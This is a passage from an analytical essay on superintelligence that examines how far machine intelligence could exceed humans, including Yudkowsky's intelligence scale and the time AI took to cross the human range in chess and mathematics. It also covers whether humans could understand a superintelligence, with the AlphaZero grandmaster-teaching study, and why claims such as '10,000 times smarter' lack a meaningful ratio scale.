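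Even if the argument succeeds, AI+ could be only slightly better than the best human. Chalmers reserves the term AI++, or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To argue that AI+ would lead to AI++, he relies on Good's intelligence explosion and assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

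He admits that this assumption could fail. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations there are. Minds beyond ours would still exist, but the gap between them and us would be far smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

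### From a dull person to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how far intelligence could exceed their own because they judge it by the differences they see between people every day. They usually imagine a scale with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. *My Childhood Role Model* instead places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line, with the last two almost touching. The line continues far to the right of Einstein.

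His reason is that the two men's brains are built almost identically. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those between either man and a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky would put planet-sized computers and other superminds from science fiction there, though he concedes that this generalises from fictional evidence. The anatomy supports the small gap between the two men, but the essay doesn't establish how far the line extends.

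Brains with similar designs can perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with running. All runners have nearly the same kind of body, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

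Harmful mutations could explain why similar brains differ so much in ability. Each generation acquires new ones, and a random fault can make a complicated machine much worse even if the machine is hard to design and hard to improve by adding random parts. The differences between people are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to build something better than the best of them.

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* considers the possibility that the range of human intelligence is enormous. On his imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The dullest person is still far above any ape, but most of the scale lies within the human species.

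Machines would then have a long way to go between the village idiot and Einstein, and would be less likely to pass us quickly. The same assumption would also strengthen the argument from apes. If evolution raised intelligence from 20 to 200 in a few million years without foresight, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

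### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's diagram seems to suggest that a machine that reached the level of a dull person would pass Einstein very soon afterwards. Games provide the longest record for testing this. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program from 1957 played at about the level of a human beginner, with a rating of around 800, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since.

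Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that AI crossed the human range similarly slowly in Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports the same for draughts. AI Impacts' summary of the same project (2020) includes two faster cases.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | About 49 years |
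| English draughts | Beginner to better than the best human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Most of these examples are games, and people choose games for human-machine contests partly because both sides have a chance. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that nobody holds such contests in filling out spreadsheets. Arithmetic would count as a very fast crossing of the human range, since electronic computers could outcalculate any person almost as soon as they worked.

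School mathematics is a more recent case. In 2021 a language model that OpenAI tested on word problems for schoolchildren got about 55 per cent right, slightly less than a small group of children aged nine to twelve. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In under four years, AI had gone from roughly the level of an ordinary child to that of some of the world's best teenagers. This was only part of the human range, since a few contestants solved all six problems and the best research is harder than contest mathematics.

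This result depends heavily on the starting date. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could solve some school algebra problems if they were written in simple English. Counting from then, as one would for chess, gives 61 years. The long crossings in games include decades when computers were very slow and few people worked on the problem, so they reflect the growth of the field as well as the width of the human range.

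In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He dated the start of that period to the language models of 2024, and noted that it had so far taken up less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He didn't withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein. The time machines take to cross the human range doesn't affect that claim, because it depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range.

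Evidence of how far ability can exceed the human level has to come from what machines do after they pass the best person. Chess programs kept improving after that point, and by July 2020 the best one was rated 3558, which is 676 points above the human record. That lead is about a third of the gap between a beginner and the human record. Programs earn these ratings mostly by playing each other, so the comparison with human ratings is rough. In draughts, researchers worked out perfect play in 2007, only 13 years after a program reached the level of the best humans. No player can do better than perfect play against a perfect opponent.

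## Whether humans could in principle understand anything a superintelligence could

The comparison with apes suggests that a better mind could have ideas no human could follow. An argument from the theory of computation leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Any mind, including a superintelligence, is a computation.
3. So no mind can reach anything that a person could not reach too.

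If this is right, a quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence under another name. People could think all its thoughts, just much later.

### A clerk with a pencil

The first step comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a clerk does when calculating by fixed rules. The clerk looks at a symbol, perhaps replaces it, moves to a neighbouring place on the paper and goes on to the next rule. A Turing machine is an idealised device that works this way with an unlimited supply of paper. Turing argued that such machines can do every calculation a rule-following clerk can do.

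The argument depends on the reverse claim, that a human can carry out any Turing machine's program, and this is easier to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that a human being can work through the program "without exercising any insight, intuition, or ingenuity", so anyone who can follow simple rules can do it.

The second step is automatically true for a superintelligence that runs as software on ordinary computers. For brains or more exotic hardware, it depends on physics. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Marcus Hutter said that the best physical theories, such as general relativity and quantum field theory, are all in a sense computable, and he called a computable universe a "plausible hypothesis". Turing's result doesn't settle the matter, because it covers methods that a clerk could follow, not everything a brain might do. According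 to an archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand this.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond any computation. Even if he is right, a clerk could still work through the program of a digital superintelligence. The first two steps of the argument are therefore fairly safe for the machines most people have in mind, but the conclusion is open to objection.

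### Thirty million years for one second

Suppose a mind performs 10^15 elementary operations a second, which is within the range of common estimates for the human brain. A clerk who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to imitate one second of its thinking. At one line per operation and 40 lines to a sheet, the stack of paper would reach more than six times as far as the Moon. A year of the mind's thinking would take the clerk 10^15 years, or roughly 70,000 times the age of the universe.

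If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they could complete one second of thought in about a day and a half, but none of them would know what the thought was about.

The mind in this example could just as well be an ordinary colleague's. People understand their colleagues without imitating them neuron by neuron, and imitating them that way wouldn't help people understand them. So the argument would still have a problem even if the clerk worked quickly.

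Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues that people can overcome this slowness. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory, and that people can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He conceded that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long enough list of cities, would still take longer to solve than the universe will last. But a superintelligence using any known exact method couldn't solve them in time either, so they don't separate its abilities from ours.

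### Following the steps without understanding them

A computer can take over the clerk's work, but it is less clear what the person then gains, because carrying out a procedure, checking its result and understanding it are different things.

A child who knows how to divide can factor 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, eventually finding 83 and 97. The child can then check the answer with one multiplication. Understanding the method would include knowing why it always works, when it would become hopelessly slow, and how to change it for a slightly different problem.

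Checking can let people rely on results well beyond their understanding. A mathematician can trust a long machine-made proof if a reliable program has verified every line. But some results are hard to check. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route through 50 cities, but confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known example of carrying out a procedure without understanding it. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following an enormous rule book. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't, and the question here is about his understanding.

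Readers made similar points in the comments on an online post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One, who knew how group theory applies to semiconductor physics, said he could have learned to manipulate Boolean logic symbols in kindergarten. Since computers build everything else from such operations, he argued, he could have performed any computation at that age. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out again any part he forgot.

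Another reader observed that people can also understand things without computing them. People can easily see, for example, that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, although nobody has added all the pairs.

If "reach" in the third step means "compute", the conclusion is true but has little bearing on understanding. The conclusion doesn't follow if "reach" means "understand". If it did, a patient ten-year-old could already understand all of physics. The ten-year-old might learn physics later, but that would depend on the ability to learn, and nobody has proved that people can learn everything.

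### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that can be explained. The post on universal explainers quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond what our brains can understand.

Deutsch offers two readings of "capacity". If it means speed and memory, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If it means an ability that no tool could supply, he thinks Rees's claim implies that the world is not explicable, and that this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

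Deutsch's reasoning relies on the idea of a jump to universality, which written numbers illustrate. With ten digits and place value, people can write any whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter to write but wouldn't add any new ones. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain has a similar threshold, and that humans have crossed it while chimpanzees have not. If so, there could be no further step like the one from apes to humans. A true AI would cross the same threshold and be a person in his sense, different from us in speed and memory but not in what it could come to understand.

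Deutsch doesn't count skill at producing human-like answers as progress toward this. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his more recent view that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticising them.

Turing proved that the threshold exists for computation by showing that a single machine can imitate all the others. Nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove anything similar about it, and Deutsch supports his claim mostly with philosophical argument and the success of science. That success is impressive, but it doesn't show that people can explain everything, because a list of what they have explained would leave out anything they can't.

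Readers of the post also questioned whether differences in speed and memory are harmless. One argued that if a theory is too large for a human mind, a limit on memory is also a limit on which theories people can entertain. Another replied that people can create as much memory as they need.

But notes on paper are not yet in anyone's mind, and it matters for this argument whether work done on paper counts as understanding. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I". In Einstein's case, the important points presumably ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. A person who owns a warehouse full of a machine's working notes may have none of their contents in mind to reason with.

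Deutsch could answer that people might connect the extra memory directly to their brains. The reader who gave the kindergarten example accepted that a slowly augmented version of himself could come to understand anything, but added that this future self still couldn't explain it to him as he is now. The claim that humans can understand anything would then depend on humans becoming superintelligent themselves.

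### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds nearly the opposite view. In 1989 he introduced the term "cognitive closure" for the condition of a mind whose ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand a particular theory. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness by introspection and brains through the senses, and neither shows what connects the two. McGinn concluded that the human mind may be unable to form the concept that would explain the connection.

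The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a related distinction between problems and mysteries in *Reflections on Language* (1975). Problems are questions that people can work on with the concepts they have, even if they haven't solved them yet, while mysteries remain as obscure as when they were first raised. Children learn a language quickly from limited evidence, he argues, because their minds are biologically prepared for certain kinds of grammar, and the same preparation makes other conceivable languages very hard to learn. He expects the human ability to do science to have similar limits. He has pointed out that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it must turn at every prime-numbered junction.

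This view allows something to be beyond human understanding without being supernatural, a possibility Deutsch rejects. McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation, and Chomsky has suggested that a species with different minds might find some of our mysteries trivial. Rats can't grasp prime numbers, but that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Deutsch's argument is stronger as a point about method. Scientists learn nothing by accepting that an explanation is beyond us, because the same could be said of any unsolved question, even though it could be true of some.

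Unlike the rat, humans also have help from writing, instruments and other people. Astronomers use cameras to detect infrared light, which nobody can see, and physicists use equations to work with curved four-dimensional space-time, which nobody can picture. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, and few of those mathematicians, if any, have followed all of it. A species can therefore know more than any of its members understands. This weakens the case that biology fixes what humanity can find out, but it is less useful for judging what one person can understand.

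A long failure to solve a problem also isn't good evidence that the problem is closed to human minds. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and in 1800 it could easily have looked like one of Chomsky's mysteries, but the eventual proof used ideas that didn't exist for most of that time.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals closed to a question can't even understand it, whereas people understand the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer. This shows that humans are not in the rat's position on consciousness. But being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that one could follow the answer, and there may be questions that no human has ever thought to ask. It is therefore very hard to show either that a particular question is closed to humans or that no question is.

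### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess allows a partial test, because machines play it far better than people and anyone can check who wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that it had still developed many concepts familiar to human players.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that humans lacked. AlphaZero represents each position as thousands of numbers, and Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights on those numbers. They compared the line of play the program preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and searched for the simplest weights *v* that satisfied this condition at each move *t*:

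*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ holds the program's internal numbers along the preferred line, and *z*⁻ holds those along a worse one. The weights pick out something the preferred line has more of. If the inequality is reversed, they pick out something the program avoids.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of single positions, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program about the best move in positions involving that concept. They dropped the concepts it failed to learn, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every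 1,000 candidates.

The human students were four grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They were not given names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

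| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a black pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour left Black's king weaker. Several moves later, AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but this combination was new to the grandmaster, who called another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept "not natural".

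The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the larger error.

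The study also had no comparison group that solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. They acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

The AlphaZero experiment is still reasonable evidence that a machine can have useful knowledge that the best humans lack, and that people can learn some of it from a few examples without anyone first putting the ideas into words. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. Nor does it show that people couldn't learn the rejected concepts, because the student in that test was a neural network and many of those concepts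 were probably not new or not general.

Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge from raw computing power, and studied only the knowledge. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas still can't search thousands of positions a second to check whether it works in a new game. The researchers didn't test whether the players became stronger overall.

Chess is also a favourable case for teaching, because the grandmasters and the machine used the same board, rules and goal, and the grandmasters were close enough to its level to recognise a good plan when they saw one. A beginner might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of everyone as AlphaZero is ahead of a beginner, it would have to teach many intermediate ideas first.

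### What remains of a difference in kind

The universality argument doesn't rule out Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which only has to do what people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5* describes his distinction between direct reach, which is what a mind can do itself, and indirect reach, which also includes what it can do by creating other minds. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. Humans would share that indirect reach if they could build a superintelligence, but building one would not give them its understanding.

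How much would stay beyond human understanding depends on how much a good teacher could reduce the work needed to grasp an idea. Discovering an idea is often much harder than learning it. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, and physics students can now learn its basics in a single course. Hutter's observation that a few simple theories describe virtually everything in physics is encouraging. A superintelligence that discovered a better set of laws might be able to teach them to people in a few years, even if no human could ever have found them.

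Some knowledge may not reduce to simple principles. The shortest accurate account of how a cell or an economy works might run to millions of pages. Someone who studied 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would study for 80,000 hours in total. If a theory took ten million hours to learn, 125 people could divide it among themselves, but none of them would understand it if that required seeing how all the parts fit together. Deutsch might object that an account this complicated, with no simple principle behind it, is a method of prediction and not an explanation. In that case the superintelligence wouldn't really understand the cell either, though it could still use the account to design drugs.

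Ten million hours is 125 times as long as 80,000, so the gap is in principle one of degree, and longer lives or augmented brains could close it. But the theory would be as inaccessible to a person with an ordinary brain and lifespan as if the gap were one of kind.

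## Why no intelligence test can show "a thousand times smarter"

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, defines artificial superintelligence as being 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that it would exist by 2035, as Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* reported. It is unclear what anyone would measure in 2035 to decide whether he had been right, although his figure sounds much more precise than "far" or "greatly".

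The comparison has also changed over the years. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, reported the CEO's forecast that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. Fortune (2024) reported his prediction of machines 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. Reports of a speech he gave in Barcelona in 2017 differ. Fortune (2017) wrote that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, or 100,000, while The Japan Times (2017) wrote that a chip would have an IQ of 10,000, or 100 times the average.

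The number in "a thousand times smarter" depends entirely on how one defines "smarter". Son disagreed on a podcast in October 2026, saying that AI would be a thousand times smarter under any definition, according to Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

Son's presentations suggest two possible sources for it. Slides by SoftBank (2015) show an AI with an IQ of 10,000, followed by a forecast of a millionfold increase in transistors on computer chips between 2010 and 2040. More recently, in AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), he said that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times, and that people will be like the fish in comparison with super AI.

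If he meant neurons, the figure is about right. A zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish, has roughly ten million neurons, and a person has 86 billion. A forecast about neurons or transistors would also be easy to check, because we can count them. But elephants have more neurons than people, so a count alone doesn't measure intelligence.

### Ranks, differences and multiples

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they support, including whether they allow statements like "10,000 times". Three of his types matter here.

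An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The places show who beat whom, but not whether the gap between two runners was a second or an hour.

On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

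A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether measured in metres or feet. By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if people can add the same constant to every value without losing anything.

Calling something "10,000 times smarter" therefore requires a ratio scale of intelligence. The best-known intelligence score is IQ, which SoftBank's slides also use.

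### How ranks become IQ scores

The designers of an IQ test give the same questions to a sample of people who resemble the wider population, usually of the same age, and put the results in order. They then fit these ranks to a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that also describes people's heights fairly well. By convention the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15:

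IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to a person's rank. Somebody who does better than 84 per cent of people is one standard deviation above the mean and scores 115. Each score therefore represents a rank, and so a degree of rarity.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score at least this | Expected number among 8 billion |
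|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The scores become guesswork well before the bottom of the table because so few people reach them. A publisher who tests 2,000 people should expect fewer than three to score 145 or higher, and probably none to reach 160.

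Even a perfect test taken by everyone alive would have a highest possible score. The top scorer among 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195. Doubling the world's population would raise this by less than two points. SoftBank's slides give Leonardo da Vinci an IQ of 205, which corresponds to one person in about 780 billion, although only about 117 billion people have ever been born.

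An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean. One person in 10^784 would score that high, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For the IQ of 10,000 on the slides, the number of people needed has about 94,600 zeros. An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population, and no population could be large enough to include these ranks, so the scores don't measure anything.

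Suppose a machine takes the perfect test along with everyone else and beats them all. It also gets about 195, since it is the best of 8 billion and one. It would get that score whether it narrowly beat the best human or was as far above that person as a person is above a goldfish. IQ scores also wouldn't show an improvement in everyone at once. If a drug made every human ten times better at reasoning overnight, the publishers would test a new sample and set its average to 100 again.

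An older version of IQ did use a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. This doesn't help Son either, because a ten-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would have to perform like a typical hundred-year-old.

### Is someone with an IQ of 130 thirty per cent smarter?

IQ's mean of 100 is a convention. Psychologists also report test results as T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A person with an IQ of 130 has a T-score of 70. The same result is 30 per cent above average on one scale and 40 per cent above average on the other, so IQ fails Stevens's test for a ratio scale.

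Specialists disagree about whether IQ is even an interval scale. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), published by a company that sells an IQ test, treats it as one, so that the ten points between 80 and 90 represent the same difference as any other ten. Stevens listed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he wrote that they try to approximate interval scales. A later table of his, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales but with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable because the designers chose to fit the ranks to a bell curve, and a different curve would change which gaps were equal.

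Some statisticians reject the whole classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its influence on statistical practice, including the design of statistical software. An analyst can reasonably average exam grades without first proving that they form an interval scale. But a multiple that changes whenever the scale's zero point is moved is a problem under any classification.

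### The general factor in people

IQ tests also rely on a fact about humans that may not hold for machines. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explained this. Statisticians can look for such a factor by finding the weighted average of the test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In humans, that average typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

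Psychologists still argue about why mental abilities correlate. The cause could be a single capacity, such as the speed of the brain, or many separate abilities that overlap or help each other develop. Either way, the correlations allow a short test to estimate a much wider range of abilities. Repeating a list of digits backwards is useless in itself, but people who can do it with long lists also tend to reason well.

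A cheap computer can repeat a million digits backwards, but that isn't evidence that it can plan a holiday. The correlation between test scores and other abilities describes differences among people, who share a brain design and have similar childhoods. A machine has neither, so the correlation may not apply to it.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to language models, treating benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the mental tests and models as the people taking them. They usually find a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

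In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those 19, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

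That is much more than in humans, but part of it comes from the choice of subjects. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks, so a strong factor needn't reflect a single underlying ability.

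Krakauer then analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later models. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, as some developers train them to reason at length before answering.

The last figure is very weak evidence for this, because random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first factor of about 60 per cent. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

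He also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. If five tests count equally, a model that is above its own average on one must be below it on another, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The correlation between competition mathematics and advanced science is more informative, because it stayed positive, at 0.59. Models that were unusually good at one for their general level tended to be unusually good at the other.

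The evidence therefore favours a general factor among the language models of those years, but leaves open whether it is weakening. None of these analyses included people, so they can't place humans and machines on a common scale. A strong factor also doesn't establish a true zero, meaning a score that represents no intelligence. Krakauer scaled his factor so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 14 and GPT-4 scores 58, but this doesn't make GPT-4 four times as intelligent, because Llama 2 does not have zero intelligence and adding a weaker model to the sample would change the ratio.

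### Temperature before thermodynamics

A defender of Son could reply that a quantity can be real long before anyone has a good scale for it. People knew that fire was hotter than ice thousands of years before the thermometer. Fahrenheit and Celsius proposed their scales in the first half of the eighteenth century, but an absolute scale came only in 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed one based on the theory of heat engines. In the final form of his scale, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the hotter one to the heat it gives off at the colder one. This holds whatever the engine is made of, and it fixes a true zero at −273.15°C.

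Suppose someone in 1750 had said that the Sun was 10,000 times hotter than a summer's day. The Sun was far hotter, but the multiple had no agreed meaning until thermodynamics supplied an absolute temperature scale. On that scale, the Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and a warm day is at about 300, so the true multiple is around 19, not 10,000. The same temperatures in Celsius would give a multiple of about 200.

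The reply is right that the lack of a scale is no evidence against superintelligence. A machine could be vastly more capable than any person even if nobody could say how many times more. But temperature had an advantage that intelligence may lack. Two objects left in contact settle at the same temperature, and if each of them matches a third, they match each other. This lets us place every object in a single order. We have no similar test for whether a chess engine is smarter than a dog. Averaging their scores over many tasks gives an answer, but that answer depends on the tasks and their weights. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence uses a rule to set the weights, but Legg and Hutter had to choose that rule.

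### What a ratio scale of intelligence would need

A ratio scale of intelligence would first need a single ranking of all minds. It would also need a zero, perhaps the performance of a system that acts at random, and a procedure for showing that one mind has twice as much intelligence as another. Finally, different tests would have to give the same multiple, just as ideal heat engines made of different materials give the same ratio between two temperatures. If a machine were 50 times better than a person at algebra and three times better at diplomacy, there would be no obvious way to combine the two multiples.

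Stevens thought that psychologists had something like a ratio scale for loudness. They asked listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another, and used the answers to build a scale whose unit is called the sone. The same method would work badly for intelligence. Listeners can hear both tones, but a chess beginner who loses to both a master and a grandmaster can't tell how far apart the two are. People judging two superintelligences would have the same problem.

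Son's forecast becomes testable if it refers to something with a ratio scale, such as time. Anyone with a clock could check whether a machine thought 10,000 times faster than a person. The same machine might make a tenth as many mistakes as a person and cost twice as much to run. It would then be 10,000 times better, ten times better or half as good, depending on whether the buyer cared about speed, accuracy or cost.

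## Units in which a gap beyond humans can be stated

A clock can show that a machine thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, but not that it thinks better. To measure the quality of thinking, researchers have used the spread of ability among people, the odds of winning a contest, the length of the tasks a machine can finish and the difficulty of the questions it can answer. These units work reasonably well for most systems built so far, but they work less well above the human level, for different reasons.

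### Multiples of the human range

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures an AI's lead over humans against the gap between the best humans and the median professional. It defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice that gap on virtually all cognitive tasks.

This replaces "far" and "greatly" with a number, but the number depends on the scale. Suppose the best person in some job gets five times as much done as the median professional. On a linear scale, the median is at 1 and the best person at 5, a gap of 4. Adding twice that gap to the best person's 5 puts ASI at 13, or 2.6 times the best person's output. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, the gap is a factor of five. Twice that gap is two factors of five, which makes ASI 25 times as productive as the best person.

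If the best person is *b* times as productive as the median person, ASI has to be 3 − 2/*b* times as productive as the best person on the linear scale, and *b*² times as productive on the logarithmic scale.

| Best person compared with the median | ASI compared with the best person, linear | ASI compared with the best person, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 25 times |
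| 20 times | 2.9 times | 400 times |
| 200 times | 2.99 times | 40,000 times |

The requirement is always less than three times the best person's output on the linear scale, and many people would hesitate to call that superintelligence. On the logarithmic scale, it is enormous in any field where a few people are exceptionally productive.

The AI Futures Project measures the gap in standard deviations. It calculates these from a ranking, as IQ tests do, using the machine's percentile among the people who do the job. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, an AI researcher has to be nine above it to count as superintelligent. About one person in nine billion billion would be that good.

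No real population is that large, so the AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. This only helps if someone on one of those Earths could match the machine. Birth and energy needs limit the size of human brains, so there may be a level of ability that no human could reach. A machine above that level would beat 100 per cent of the people on every Earth, and the formula would put it an infinite number of standard deviations above the median, however small its lead over the best possible human.
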